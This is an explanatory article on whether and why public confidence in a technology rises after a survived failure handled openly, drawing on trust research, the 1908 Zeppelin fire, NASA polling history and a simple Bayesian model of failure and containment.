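# Why public confidence in a technology can rise after a non-fatal failure that is handled openly

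## What is a survived failure, and what would it mean for confidence to rise?

A survived failure is a technology's public failure in which nobody dies. In an early example, on 5 August 1908, engine trouble forced the German airship LZ 4 to land in a field at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart. A gust tore the airship from its moorings and it burned, but nobody died. Within days Germans were sending its builder, Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, money to build another.

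Failures usually reduce the public's goodwill toward a technology, so cases where it seems to rise have drawn attention. Customer researchers describe a similar effect, the service recovery paradox, in which some customers end up more satisfied after a well-repaired failure than after no failure. Judging whether anything similar happens with airships, reactors or self-driving cars requires both evidence and a definition of "more confidence", which can refer to several different comparisons.

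A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In aviation, the term has a technical meaning: two aircraft avoid a collision but come closer than a set minimum distance. *Before crisis* (Mehta, Tam and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition in an experiment on drones. A drone that strays too near a jet is a near miss even if nobody outside the control room hears of it, but it counts as a survived failure only once the public knows. Publicity also seems to change how people judge a near miss. *Before crisis* cites earlier work by Dillon and Tinsley, in which people rated managers whose decisions ended in a near miss as highly as managers whose decisions ended well. When the near miss appeared in a news story, trust fell.

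The operator is the company or agency that builds or runs the technology and is responsible for its failures. Openness means that the operator tells the public promptly and fully what failed, including facts that harm the operator. The root cause is the underlying fault whose removal would have prevented the failure, and it may differ from the first explanation. For example, if a drone strays because its pilot entered the wrong flight details and the software accepts any figures, replacing the pilot leaves the fault in the software. Containment is the chance that a failure kills nobody. One survived failure is weak evidence about containment, because the outcome may have been due as much to luck as to design.

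### Trust in the operator, confidence in the machine

Much of the research on repairing trust uses the definition from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it, which people sometimes do for reasons other than trust.

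The definition applies to a party that acts with a will of its own. An airship has no will, so strictly speaking people trust the operator. They have confidence in the airship, meaning that they expect it to work without serious harm.

Mayer and colleagues argue that trust depends largely on how the truster judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, which together make up trustworthiness. Ability is skill in the relevant domain; a good engineer may be bad with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

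This matters after a failure because the breakdown, such as a burnt airship, is evidence about ability, while the operator's response, such as a statement the next morning, is mostly evidence about integrity.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, produced this split in a laboratory. Students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview. In it, the recruiter raised an accusation that the candidate had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return in her last job because she did not know the tax code well enough. In one version she apologised and took responsibility. In another she denied it and blamed office politics. Some of the students then read an official ruling that she was guilty. On a seven-point scale, they rated her competence about the same whether she had apologised (4.30) or denied it (4.10), but they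 rated her integrity 4.60 if she had apologised and 2.62 if she had denied it.

Her integrity rating did not end up higher than it began, though. In a pilot study, other students rated the candidate before they heard any accusation, and gave her 5.64 for competence and 5.32 for integrity. When she apologised and no ruling followed, her integrity rating was again 5.32, but her competence rating was 4.56, about a point lower than in the pilot.

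Apology did not work for every kind of wrong either. When she was accused of understating the gains on purpose, her integrity was rated 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial that no ruling contradicted. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. People infer little about ability from one poor performance, because capable people have bad days, but they infer a great deal about character from one dishonest act, because they assume that honest people never cheat.

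### Three comparisons

Suppose a poll finds that 60 per cent of the public have confidence in a new kind of aircraft. One of the aircraft makes a crash landing, and the figure drops to 45. The operator publishes everything it learns, and some months later the figure is 58. Suppose too that the later figure would have been 40 if the operator had hidden the failure.

Confidence has climbed 13 points from its low point, which is a rebound. It is also 18 points higher than it would have been under secrecy, which is a relative gain. But it is 2 points lower than before the crash, so there has been no absolute rise. A newspaper could correctly report that confidence was climbing, and an engineer could correctly reply that the crash had reduced support for the aircraft.

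A pollster can collect only three of those four numbers, because the fourth is the confidence people would have had if the operator had kept quiet. Evidence of a relative gain therefore has to come from experiments, or from similar failures that operators handled differently.

Mehta and colleagues ran such an experiment on 435 Australians, a sample that matched the census. Everyone read a news story about a fictional drone company, then a story in which one of its drones nearly hit a passenger jet, then a story in which the company responded with an apology, an excuse or a denial that there had been a real crisis. Participants rated the company's trustworthiness after each story. Among those whose second story gave strong winds as the cause, average ratings followed the same pattern as in the invented poll.

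| | Before | After the failure | Later, open response | Later, other response | Rebound | Relative gain | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented poll (per cent) | 60 | 45 | 58 | 40 (failure hidden) | 13 | 18 | None (2 lower) |
| Mehta and colleagues (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.75 | 4.19 | 4.51 (apology) | 4.05 (denial) | 0.32 | 0.46 | None (0.24 lower) |

The parallel is loose in one respect, because these readers already knew about the near miss and the denial could not conceal it. The result also depended on the cause. When the second story blamed the drone's pilot for entering the wrong flight details, apology's lead over denial shrank to 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance with about 70 people in each group.

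Whether confidence has risen after a failure depends on which earlier level it is compared with. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated their trust in a robot at the outset, after it succeeded at a construction-style task, after it failed, and after it apologised with a sad face. On a delivery task, the apology recovered 44 per cent of the lost trust, and trust returned to its starting level. These results can both be true if the early success had raised trust and the loss is measured from that peak. On an information-gathering task, the apology recovered 38 per cent and left trust four points below the start. Trust therefore recovered fully only on the delivery task, and only when compared with the outset rather than the peak.

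Absolute rises in trust are harder to find. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises work by Esterwood and Robert, who tried several ways of repairing trust in robots that failed more than once. None restored trust to its earlier level. However, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes research in which trust rose above its initial level when the robot's behaviour showed that it had improved. Apologies and promises alone did not have this effect.

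### What polls, use, donations and share prices measure

People answering a poll usually have nothing at stake, and they may answer a different question from the one asked. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a survey on the risks of mobile phones in which people reported high trust in friends and family as sources of information, yet also reported knowing more about the subject than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that they were answering an easier question, whether they trust their friends in general. A poll on a new aircraft could likewise pick up feelings about flying or about the government.

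It also matters what the poll asks people to trust. Mehta and colleagues asked separately about the drone company, the drone industry and the use of drones to monitor traffic. People who trusted the company more tended to trust the industry more, and those who trusted the industry were more willing to accept the drones. This pattern is consistent with trust transfer, the spread of trust or distrust from one organisation to its industry or technology. The link between trust in the company and trust in the industry was stronger after the near miss than before it (a standardised coefficient of 0.87 against 0.71). These are correlations, so they don't show which attitude affects which.

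Measuring confidence by use has the advantage that users are risking something, but people also use things they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues note that a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. A commuter with only one railway line, for example, will probably keep riding after a derailment. The pilot of the accountant study provides a small example. Before any accusation, students rated their readiness to hire the candidate at 5.28 out of 7, but their willingness to make themselves vulnerable to her, which included not keeping an eye on her, at only 3.91.

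Donations show how strongly some people feel, but a committed minority can raise a fortune while most of the country stays doubtful. People could also give to Count Zeppelin out of sympathy or national pride, without having to fly in his next airship.

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn. To isolate the effect of an accident, researchers look at the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that overall market movements do not explain. The abnormal return reflects lawsuits, repair bills and rivals' prospects as well as any change in what customers think. A share price can recover because the accident cost less than investors feared, even if passengers are still just as nervous.

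### Why a lasting fall is the default expectation

The standard statement of the ordinary expectation is the asymmetry principle from Slovic (1993), *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, which holds that people build trust slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. To test it, Slovic and three colleagues gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some favourable (the plant keeps good records of its operations and fuel shipments) and some unfavourable (its record keeping turns out to be poor). The bad news lowered trust in the managers more than the good news raised it. If this were true everywhere, one failure would outweigh a long run of honest statements, so handling a failure well could hardly ever raise confidence above where it began.

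The pattern has also appeared outside nuclear power. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, report results consistent with it from a survey of 393 student nurses, although the survey also showed that open communication about risks at work helped to build trust in the first place. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the pattern in a British survey of 396 people on genetically modified food, and saw two possible explanations. Bad news may carry more weight than good news, or people may give more weight to news that fits their existing views, which in Britain already leaned against modified food.

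The second explanation has some support. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's responses depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. If prior attitudes partly shape the response, a well-liked technology should lose less public confidence after a failure than a nuclear plant would.

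Eiser and White report that news about an organisation's policies affects trust more than news about a single event, presumably because a policy covers many occasions. A survived failure is a single event, so on this evidence it should damage trust less than proof that the operator had been cutting corners for years. Eiser and White also sort experts' judgements into hits, misses and false alarms, and identify one type of error that raises trust.

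Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, tested the asymmetry with money. Chinese students could take a safe 10 yuan each for themselves and a partner, or gamble on a larger pot that the partner could split evenly (15 each) or selfishly (8 for the student, 22 for the partner). After learning what the partner had chosen, they played again. A selfish choice reduced their willingness to gamble more than a fair one increased it, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). When a lottery decided the split, there was no significant asymmetry. In a second study, students were given descriptions instead of experiencing the outcomes, and good and bad news had effects of similar size.

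That last result could weaken the principle considerably, because most people learn of a technology's failures from descriptions. But Slovic's statements were also descriptions, and they did produce an asymmetry. The results may differ because a nuclear plant frightens people in a way that losing 7 yuan does not, but nobody has settled this.

The accountant experiments suggest that the asymmetry between competence and integrity may lie less in how far ratings fall after an accusation than in how far they recover after an apology. In the pilot, the accusation of ignorance lowered judged competence by 2.96 points, and the accusation of cheating lowered judged integrity by 2.97. In the main study, competence recovered to 4.56 after an apology, but integrity only to 2.73.

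The review *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* describes a related distinction drawn by Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist. In their account, confidence is based on objective standards of performance, and an event that breaches those standards destroys it. Social trust is based on shared values and is much more resilient. They argue that earlier studies found an asymmetry because those studies had mainly measured confidence. On that view, a survived failure damages confidence, and an operator who answers for it openly is appealing to social trust.

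## Has public support ever risen after a failure?

The best-known case is the LZ-4 airship fire at Echterdingen. After the fire left Count Zeppelin close to ruin, Germans gave him more than six million marks. *The crash of LZ-4 and the Miracle at Echterdingen*, a short popular account, says that the public rallied instead of losing faith and that its donations made the next thirty years of airships possible. Fuller accounts confirm the donations and the enthusiasm but leave more doubt about what caused them.

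### The fire and the money

Zeppelin, a retired cavalry general, had failed before. As Klagholz recounts in *Der Tag von Echterdingen* (2008), his first airship flew for 18 minutes in July 1900, but he then ran out of money and had to scrap it. In 1906 a storm destroyed his second, LZ 2, after it had landed safely. People mocked him as the fool of Lake Constance. Opinion began to turn in his favour that October, when LZ 3 flew well, and a year later the German parliament set aside more than 2.5 million marks to buy LZ 3 and build LZ 4. The condition was that LZ 4 had to stay out for 24 hours, cover at least 700 kilometres and return to its starting point.

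On 1 July 1908, LZ 4 flew over Switzerland for twelve hours. Haude (2010), in *Starre und weniger starre Systeme*, argues that Germans began to identify the airship with their nation mainly because of this successful flight. When the 24-hour test began on 4 August, thousands of people cheered in each town along the Rhine.

Strictly, LZ 4 had failed the test by that evening, when a faulty engine forced it down on the river near Oppenheim. The crew repaired the engine and flew on, but it failed again, and at about eight the next morning they landed near Echterdingen, within reach of the Daimler works that had made the engine. Between 40,000 and 100,000 people came to see the ship. At about three in the afternoon a squall tore it loose, carried it over the crowd and drove it into apple trees a kilometre away, where its 15,000 cubic metres of hydrogen burned in seconds. The Spectator (1908) reported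 that several soldiers who had been holding the ship down were seriously injured, but that nobody died. Given the size of the crowd underneath, the absence of deaths owed a good deal to luck.

Klagholz puts the final sum at 6.25 million marks, worth nearly 60 million euros when he wrote, and calls it the largest voluntary collection in the history of the German Empire. Schnürer (2009), in *Aeroplanes and airships as national and collective symbols in Western Europe*, gives five million marks after six weeks. A cable printed in the New Zealand Herald's *The Zeppelin Fund* (1908) gave a closing total of £146,500, or about 2.9 million marks, but it may have covered just one of several collections. Even the lowest figure would have paid for several airships, since the government had granted 400,000 marks towards building LZ 4.

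According to Klagholz, ministers also gave in to public opinion and agreed to treat the 24-hour flight as a success, so the count received the promised support even though his airship had not passed the test.

### Was the gift spontaneous?

According to museum-digital's *Quittung* (2024), a catalogue entry for one of the fund's printed receipts, the collection was a professional operation from the start, so the legend of a spontaneous "people's gift" is only partly true.

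The newspapers confirm how quickly the fundraising began. On 6 August the Hallesche Zeitung (1908), in Halle, printed the news of the fire alongside the first appeals for money. Newspapers in Stuttgart had already opened collections, and one in Lübeck had called on every German paper to join in. In Mannheim the committee of the German Air Fleet League met as soon as the news arrived and voted to start a fund, and the Lanz family immediately pledged 50,000 marks to it. Zeppelin also had a gifted publicist in Hugo Eckener, a former critic who had joined his staff. Klagholz gives Eckener most of the credit for that summer's favourable coverage, and adds that the airship had been raising newspapers' sales.

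Institutions soon took over much of the work. A national committee in Berlin printed its own appeal, the *Spendenaufruf* (1908) now held by the Deutsches Museum. Two weeks after the fire, an annuity company in Stuttgart was mailing receipts on printed forms. One in museum-digital's collection, sent to the mayor of Baden-Baden, is for 11,086.80 marks. The press exaggerated the donations. Three days after the fire, a cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Zeppelin and Ærial Flight* (1908) reported that Germans had already offered enough for twenty airships. At 400,000 marks each, twenty would have cost eight million marks, more than the fund ever raised.

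Nobody expected the accident, so nobody can have planned a collection for it. Several groups began collecting separately on the same afternoon, presumably because each thought that people would give. According to another museum-digital entry, 900,000 marks came in during the first 24 hours, too early for a national committee to have achieved much. Organisation probably explains how the fund reached almost every town, but not why people there were willing to give.

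### The fund that followed a success

Seventeen years later Eckener sought public donations again, this time without a disaster to prompt them. *The Zeppelin-Eckener Spende* (2010) describes the attempt. In 1924 the company's LZ 126 had shown that an airship could cross an ocean, but the company could not afford to build another for passengers. Eckener launched a public fund in August 1925, and he and his officers toured the country giving lectures. The organisers sold postcards, coins and stamps, and the Zeppelin Museum has examples of separate cards for workers, country people and mothers. The campaign appealed openly to national pride in a country still smarting from defeat. It raised about 2.5 million of the 7 million marks that the new ship needed. The finance ministry reluctantly added a million, and the company found the rest.

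The gap between the two funds does not measure the effect of the fire, because too much else had changed. In 1908 the interior minister released 500,000 marks to the count on the day of the accident. In 1925 the government opposed the fund, partly because it feared offending the wartime Allies, and banned collecting in its offices and in schools. By then the count had also died, and the inflation of 1923 had wiped out many people's savings.

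The 1925 fund shows that skilled organisers and a patriotic appeal could fall well short of six million marks, even after a technical triumph. Something else contributed in 1908, and the fire is one of several possible explanations.

### Openness or national feeling?

Zeppelin could hardly have hidden a fire that tens of thousands of people had watched, but he was frank about his engines. On 6 August the Hallesche Zeitung printed a telegram in which he told a Berlin official that a small wheel in one engine had cracked, that an engine had not withstood the heat, and that the metal of a bearing had since melted. He had evidently written it before the fire, because he also said he meant to fly home soon. Readers deciding whether to donate could therefore know that the engines had failed.

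The appeals on the same page asked Germans to unite behind a bold inventor, but did not give this frankness as a reason. The paper's own article called the loss wholly undeserved and agreed with another newspaper that helping him was a national duty.

Donors did not wait to learn the cause of the accident. The Hallesche Zeitung reported that an engine had exploded when a gondola struck the ground, while Klagholz, writing a century later, blames static electricity. August von Parseval, who built a rival type of airship without a rigid frame, told an audience in Cologne that the rigid design was at fault. Haude found that newspaper commentators almost unanimously rejected this and blamed bad luck, and that they did so again after later Zeppelin accidents, except when they could blame the government. In the drone experiment by Mehta and colleagues, an apology helped most when readers believed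 that strong winds had caused the near miss. Zeppelin had the advantage of a similar belief from the first day, without having to apologise.

The evidence for national feeling is more direct. Hush-Kit's *From the Lying Brothers to Lilienthal* (2020) cites a psychological study of "Zeppelin enthusiasm" carried out in 1908, soon after the fire. The historian Peter Fritzsche reports that the study's participants spoke of awe at the ship's size, satisfaction that people had conquered the air, and pride in Germany's achievement. None of these is a judgement about safety or the count's honesty.

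Patriotism is too simple a label, however, because Haude shows that Germans admired the airship for different and sometimes opposite reasons. People who agreed on little else could therefore give to the same fund. South Germans enjoyed seeing a man from Württemberg show up the Prussian army, which had long resisted his ideas. Some Social Democratic newspapers hailed the airship as a step towards socialism.

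The loss of LZ 2 provides a rough comparison. The operator was the same and the accident was similar, with a storm wrecking an airship that had already landed, but no national gift followed. A week after Echterdingen, the Hallesche Zeitung remarked that in the autumn of 1906 enthusiasm had been too weak for private collections to raise enough. Between the two losses, the count had impressed the public by flying LZ 3 and crossing Switzerland. The surveys on nuclear power and food described earlier found that people's existing trust shaped how they took bad news, and the reactions to the two airship losses fit that pattern.

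It is harder to say whether Germans also became more confident in airships, because nobody polled them. Klagholz reports that the passenger line founded in 1909 carried 35,000 people on 1,500 trips before the First World War, so many were willing to take the risk. But no such line existed before the fire, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Some of the support was plainly affection. When LZ 5 hit a pear tree in May 1909, a man from nearby Göppingen carved a nutcracker from the wood and sent it to the count with a poem that called him stiff, hard and firm like the tree.

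### NASA's ratings and the repair of Hubble

Pollsters asked the public about NASA, the American space agency, before and after several failures. The table shows the percentage who rated NASA's work "excellent" or "good", and the percentage who wanted its funding kept level or raised. It combines figures from three Gallup reports, *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003), *Americans Express Confidence in NASA*, and a poll taken a week after the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

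| Poll | Excellent or good | Keep or raise funding | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 46 | not asked | NASA had admitted the flaw in Hubble's mirror |
| May 1991 | 64 | 65 | |
| September 1993 | 43 | 46 | NASA had lost the Mars Observer probe |
| December 1993 | 61 | 53 | Astronauts had repaired Hubble |
| July 1994 | 57 | not asked | |
| November 1998 | 76 | 68 | John Glenn, aged 77, had flown on the shuttle |
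| July 1999 | 64 | 63 | |
| December 1999 | 53 | 65 | NASA had lost two Mars probes |
| February 2003 | 82 (reworded) | 74 | Columbia had broken up, killing seven |
| September 2003 | 50 | not asked | |
| June 2005 | 53 | not asked | |

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that its main mirror had the wrong shape, which blurred its pictures. In December 1993, spacewalking astronauts fitted optics that corrected the fault. In a Gallup poll that began a few days after the crew landed, NASA's rating was 61 per cent, up 18 points from September.

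That is a rebound rather than an absolute rise, because the rating had been 64 per cent in May 1991. The May 1991 rating also came after the failure, since Hubble was already in orbit with its faulty mirror. Gallup's series starts in July 1990, just after the flaw became public, so it doesn't show how the public rated NASA before then.

NASA's rating had risen by the same 18 points once before, from July 1990 to May 1991, while Hubble's mirror was still uncorrected. Fuel leaks had grounded the shuttles in the summer of 1990, and they were flying again by the following spring. The rating evidently changed in response to news about NASA as a whole, not just Hubble.

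The September 1993 figure has a similar complication. NASA had lost contact with Mars Observer that August, about three weeks before the poll, and Gallup attributes the low rating to that loss as well as to Hubble. Some of the recovery by December may have come from the probe dropping out of the news. The Hubble repair probably still helped, because NASA had passed a public test of its competence on the same machine that had embarrassed it. The December poll came before NASA released the first sharp pictures in January, so people were responding to the spacewalks and the agency's account of them.

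Public support for keeping or raising NASA's budget rose by only 7 points between September and December 1993, to 53 per cent, well below its 1991 level of 65 per cent.

Public support for NASA fell after two losses in 1999. In September of that year it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, and within about a week it told the public that one team had worked in English units and another in metric. The failure killed nobody, and NASA explained it quickly despite the embarrassment, so it met most of the conditions that should help an operator. But in early December NASA also lost the Mars Polar Lander, and a poll taken days later put its rating at 53 per cent, down 11 points from July. Because of the second loss, it is impossible to tell whether openness about the first did any good, but any benefit was too small to prevent the drop.

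### Apollo 13 on the day and on film

Apollo 13 should be the best test, but the polling record is thin. In April 1970 an oxygen tank burst on the way to the Moon, and for almost four days the world followed the effort to bring three astronauts home alive. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, compiles several decades of surveys, including one from that month on whether the government should pay to send people to the Moon. He notes that more than half were in favour only in October 1965, so fewer than half were in April 1970. His chart gives only the month, so the interviews may have taken place before or after the explosion. Either way, people who thought the Moon a waste of money could still have admired the rescue.

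The rise in public support that people sometimes connect with Apollo 13 came 25 years after the mission. Launius reports that the share of Americans who called the space programme very or extremely important rose in 1995 after falling for several years. That summer, the film *Apollo 13* opened and a shuttle docked with the Russian space station Mir for the first time. The pollsters' analysts could think of no other likely causes, and the figures don't distinguish between the effects of the two events.

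Launius also describes a sudden change that summer in public preference, from robotic missions to human ones. But his chart has no poll on the question between May 1991 and August 1995, so opinion could have shifted at any time in those four years. It may hardly have shifted at all, because Gallup's own figures for three of the dates on the chart already have human missions ahead, by 43 to 40 in July 1989, 48 to 34 in July 1990 and 49 to 39 in May 1991. If the film did win people over, it did so by telling them about a rescue that they knew had worked.

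### When people died

The failures that people survived need to be compared with fatal ones, such as NASA's two fatal shuttle accidents. If support rises because a failure is handled openly and kills no one, it should not have risen after Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, or after Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

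Support rose after both. In early 1984, 69 per cent of Americans wanted NASA's funding kept or raised. In the two days after the Challenger disaster the figure was 76. It was 65 per cent in December 1999 and 74 per cent a week after Columbia. These gains of 7 and 9 points come from the same question each time. (A poll the day after Columbia found 80 per cent, but it left out the usual reminder that taxpayers foot the bill.)

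NASA's job rating rose far more after the Columbia disaster, from 53 to 82 per cent, but that rise deserves less weight. Gallup asked people to rate the agency "looking beyond the tragedy", and suspects that this wording raised the scores. It reached only 462 people, all on one day. The 53 per cent was also a low starting point, because it was recorded days after the loss of the Polar Lander. By September 2003, when Gallup had restored the old wording, the rating was 50 per cent. Two weeks earlier, the official investigators had reported that NASA had kept flying with a fault it knew about.

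Support for a programme is also different from confidence in its safety. After both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, Gallup asked how much confidence people had that NASA could prevent another one, and both times 38 per cent answered "a great deal". Gallup published no figure from before either accident, so it is unclear whether confidence had risen or fallen. By June 2005, with the shuttle about to fly again, the figure was 20 per cent. The day after the Columbia accident, 82 per cent wanted the shuttle programme to continue, although 71 per cent said they had expected something like the accident to happen sooner or later. Many people evidently supported the shuttle even though they thought it was dangerous. The share willing to ride in it was 38 per cent soon after Challenger, 34 per cent in 1991 and 31 per cent a week after Columbia.

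### Sympathy and patriotism as rivals

Political scientists call the jump in a president's popularity at the start of an international crisis a rally round the flag. The public unites in support of a national institution under strain, and the effect usually fades. If something similar happens after accidents, support should rise immediately, before anyone knows the cause, and then fall back.

Support for NASA's budget rose within two days of the Challenger disaster, long before the inquiry reported, and by July 1989 it had returned to its 1984 level of 69 per cent. After Columbia, support for continuing the shuttle programme fell from 82 per cent to 74 per cent by 2005, though the later question, unlike the earlier one, did not mention the astronauts who had died. Donations to Zeppelin also came quickly, beginning within hours of the loss of his airship.

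Sympathy and patriotism are hard to separate in polls of Americans about an American agency. The 1908 reports help a little, because foreigners could pity the count without sharing in German pride. *The Times* of London wrote of his "heart-breaking ill-fortune", as Schnürer notes, and a magazine in Bern started a fund for a new airship after the news arrived. But *The Times* also raised the possibility that airships could be used as weapons against Britain, and the large sums on record came from German towns, firms and families. This suggests that much of the giving depended on national feeling as well as sympathy.

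Rallying does not explain the Hubble case, because NASA's rating did not surge after the news of the faulty mirror or the loss of Mars Observer. It was low after each and recovered later, once something had gone right. The lowest ratings in Gallup's series followed failures that killed nobody. The highest rating, though flawed, came after a failure that killed seven people. A blurred telescope makes an agency look incompetent, and the public has nobody to grieve for. The Echterdingen accident also killed nobody, but it did have a victim, a man of 70 who had spent his fortune on the airship and watched it burn.

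### The trouble with famous cases

Echterdingen and Apollo 13 are failures that won the public over, but they are famous partly because they turned out so well, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose that 100 technologies fail without killing anyone, and that public support falls in 90 cases and rises in 10. Historians and film-makers will be drawn to the 10, so someone who had read all their accounts would overestimate how often support rises, even if every account were accurate. LZ 2 belongs with the other 90, and few people outside the history of airships have heard of it.

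The timing of the polls also creates a selection problem. Gallup published no rating of NASA between May 1991 and September 1993, or between December 1999 and February 2003, and each gap ended with a poll taken soon after a spacecraft was lost. Polls taken at an agency's worst moments will show many recoveries, because an unusually low rating tends to be followed by a higher one whatever the agency does. The September 1993 rating of 43 per cent was the lowest in the series, so some rise by December was likely even without a repair.

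A fairer test would choose the failures before looking at the results. It could, for example, take every spacecraft that one agency lost and compare the last poll before each loss with the first one after it. Among NASA's non-fatal losses, Gallup's polls allow this comparison only for Mars Observer in 1993 and the two Mars probes in 1999. NASA's rating fell by 21 points in the first case and 11 points in the second.

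## Why might a reasonable person trust a technology more after it fails?

Germans paid for another airship after LZ 4 burned, while Americans rated NASA lower after it lost two Mars probes. Sympathy and national pride may explain much of that difference, but someone with no feelings about either operator could also have gained or lost trust. A failure that kills no one should raise that person's estimate of how often the technology fails and lower their estimate of how often its failures kill. Which change matters more depends on what they believed beforehand.

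Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. The economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) uses it to define good news about a quality as an observation that shifts belief towards higher values of that quality, whatever one believed before. For example, a period without failure is good news about a system with an unknown failure rate. A survived failure is harder to classify because a passenger's risk depends on two unknown rates, and the evidence raises the estimate of one while lowering the estimate of the other.

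### A small model

The chance that one use of a technology kills somebody is the failure rate multiplied by the chance that a failure kills, which is 1 minus containment. The numbers that follow are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy but are far too high for a real airline.

Suppose people expect a new air taxi to fail on 1 per cent of flights, and think a failure is as likely as not to kill someone. They would therefore estimate the risk of a fatal failure at 0.5 per cent per flight.

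People hold such estimates with more or less certainty, which a Beta distribution is a convenient way to express. It spreads a person's belief over every possible rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and its shape depends on two numbers that work roughly like counts of past outcomes. Someone whose belief about the failure rate is Beta(1,99) thinks as if they had seen 1 failure and 99 successes, so their average estimate is 1 in 100. For containment, someone whose belief is Beta(2,2) thinks as if they had seen two failures that killed nobody and two that killed someone. Their average estimate is one half, but the belief is vague, with nearly a one-in-three chance that true containment is below 25 per cent or above 75 per cent.

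Updating a belief means adding one to the right count. Suppose the air taxi's next flight fails and everyone survives. The belief about the failure rate becomes Beta(2,99), which has an average of 2/101, or 1.98 per cent. The belief about containment becomes Beta(3,2), which has an average of 60 per cent, so the chance that a failure is fatal falls from 50 per cent to 40. The fatal risk is therefore 1.98 per cent times 0.4, or about 0.79 per cent. The passengers' survival was reassuring, but the expected failure rate nearly doubled, so a reasonable person should now have less confidence in the air taxi.

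People might instead expect a crewed test rocket to fail on one flight in five, with a Beta(20,80) belief about its failure rate and the same vague belief about containment as before. The risk of a fatal failure on each flight starts at 10 per cent. After a survived failure, the expected failure rate barely moves, from 20 per cent to 20.8, while the chance of a failure being fatal again drops from 50 per cent to 40. The fatal risk falls to about 8.3 per cent, so confidence should rise.

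| Next flight | Air taxi: fatal risk afterwards (0.50% before) | Test rocket: fatal risk afterwards (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fails | 0.495% | 9.9% |
| A failure kills nobody | 0.79% | 8.3% |
| A failure kills someone | 1.19% | 12.5% |

For the rocket, a survived failure is more reassuring than a flawless flight, because a flawless flight is no test of containment.

If everything else stays the same, including the 100 imagined trials, a survived failure should increase confidence when the expected failure rate is above about 3.8 per cent and reduce it when the rate is lower. But this threshold also depends on how settled each belief is. If people had started with Beta(200,200) for the rocket's containment, as if they had already watched 400 failures, one more survived failure would have taught them almost nothing about containment, and their estimate of the fatal risk would have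 risen from 10 per cent to 10.4. The case for gaining confidence is therefore strongest when people know that a technology fails but have little idea how dangerous its failures are. Zeppelin's airships in 1908 come fairly close, since Germans already knew that engines stopped and storms wrecked the ships.

The expected failure rate rose for both the air taxi and the rocket, so someone judging how well an operator does its job, rather than passenger safety, should rate it lower in both cases. That fits the fall in NASA's ratings after it lost the Mars probes, which had nobody on board.

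### Records that look too clean

A failure can also be reassuring because it shows that someone can detect failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) work out the least confidence that a test record can justify in safety-critical software when an assessor suspects that the tests may not be independent. A long run of successes might then mean that the software is good, but it might also mean that the tests are too easy or that failures are going undetected.

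In one example, an assessor starts out 75 per cent confident that a safety system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. Flawless tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but past a certain point they lower it. In another example, about self-driving cars, a record with a few failures can eventually support near-certainty that the cars are as safe as an average human driver, which a spotless record cannot do.

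This is a weaker reason for trust than it may sound. Salako and Zhao calculate a worst case, which is more pessimistic than most people would be, and they find that each extra failure takes much more testing to make up for. The effect also disappears if the assessor thinks the software might contain no faults, as a simple reactor protection system might, because flawless testing then never reduces confidence.

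### Adding the operator's honesty

On the figures so far, the air taxi's failure should cost it confidence. The operator's response can reverse that.

Suppose half of operators are honest. After a non-fatal failure, honest operators disclose everything 90 per cent of the time, and dishonest operators do so 20 per cent. An honest operator's repair also cuts the failure rate by 60 per cent, while a dishonest operator's repair leaves it unchanged.

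Suppose 200 operators, 100 honest and 100 dishonest, have just had such a failure. If 90 of the honest operators and 20 of the dishonest ones disclose it, an operator that discloses has a 90 in 110 chance of being honest, or 82 per cent. An honest operator's repair removes 60 per cent of the failure rate and a dishonest operator's removes none, so on average a disclosing operator's repair removes 82 per cent of 60 per cent, or about half. This lowers the fatal risk from 0.79 per cent to about 0.40 per cent, which is below the 0.50 per cent that people assumed before the failure.

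The other 90 operators conceal the failure, and only 10 of them are honest. If a journalist exposes one of the 90, the chance that the operator is honest is 11 per cent, and the risk of a fatal failure is about 0.74 per cent.

The same failure in the same aircraft therefore raises confidence under one operator and lowers it under another. The difference between the two outcomes, 0.34 percentage points of fatal risk, is the relative gain from openness.

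The improvement depends heavily on the repair. If honest operators' repairs removed less than about 45 per cent of the failure rate, disclosure would not bring the fatal risk back below 0.50 per cent. If the repairs removed none of it, the risk would stay at 0.79 per cent however candid the operator was. The model also assumes that honest operators are the ones who can fix the machine, so it does not separate integrity from ability.

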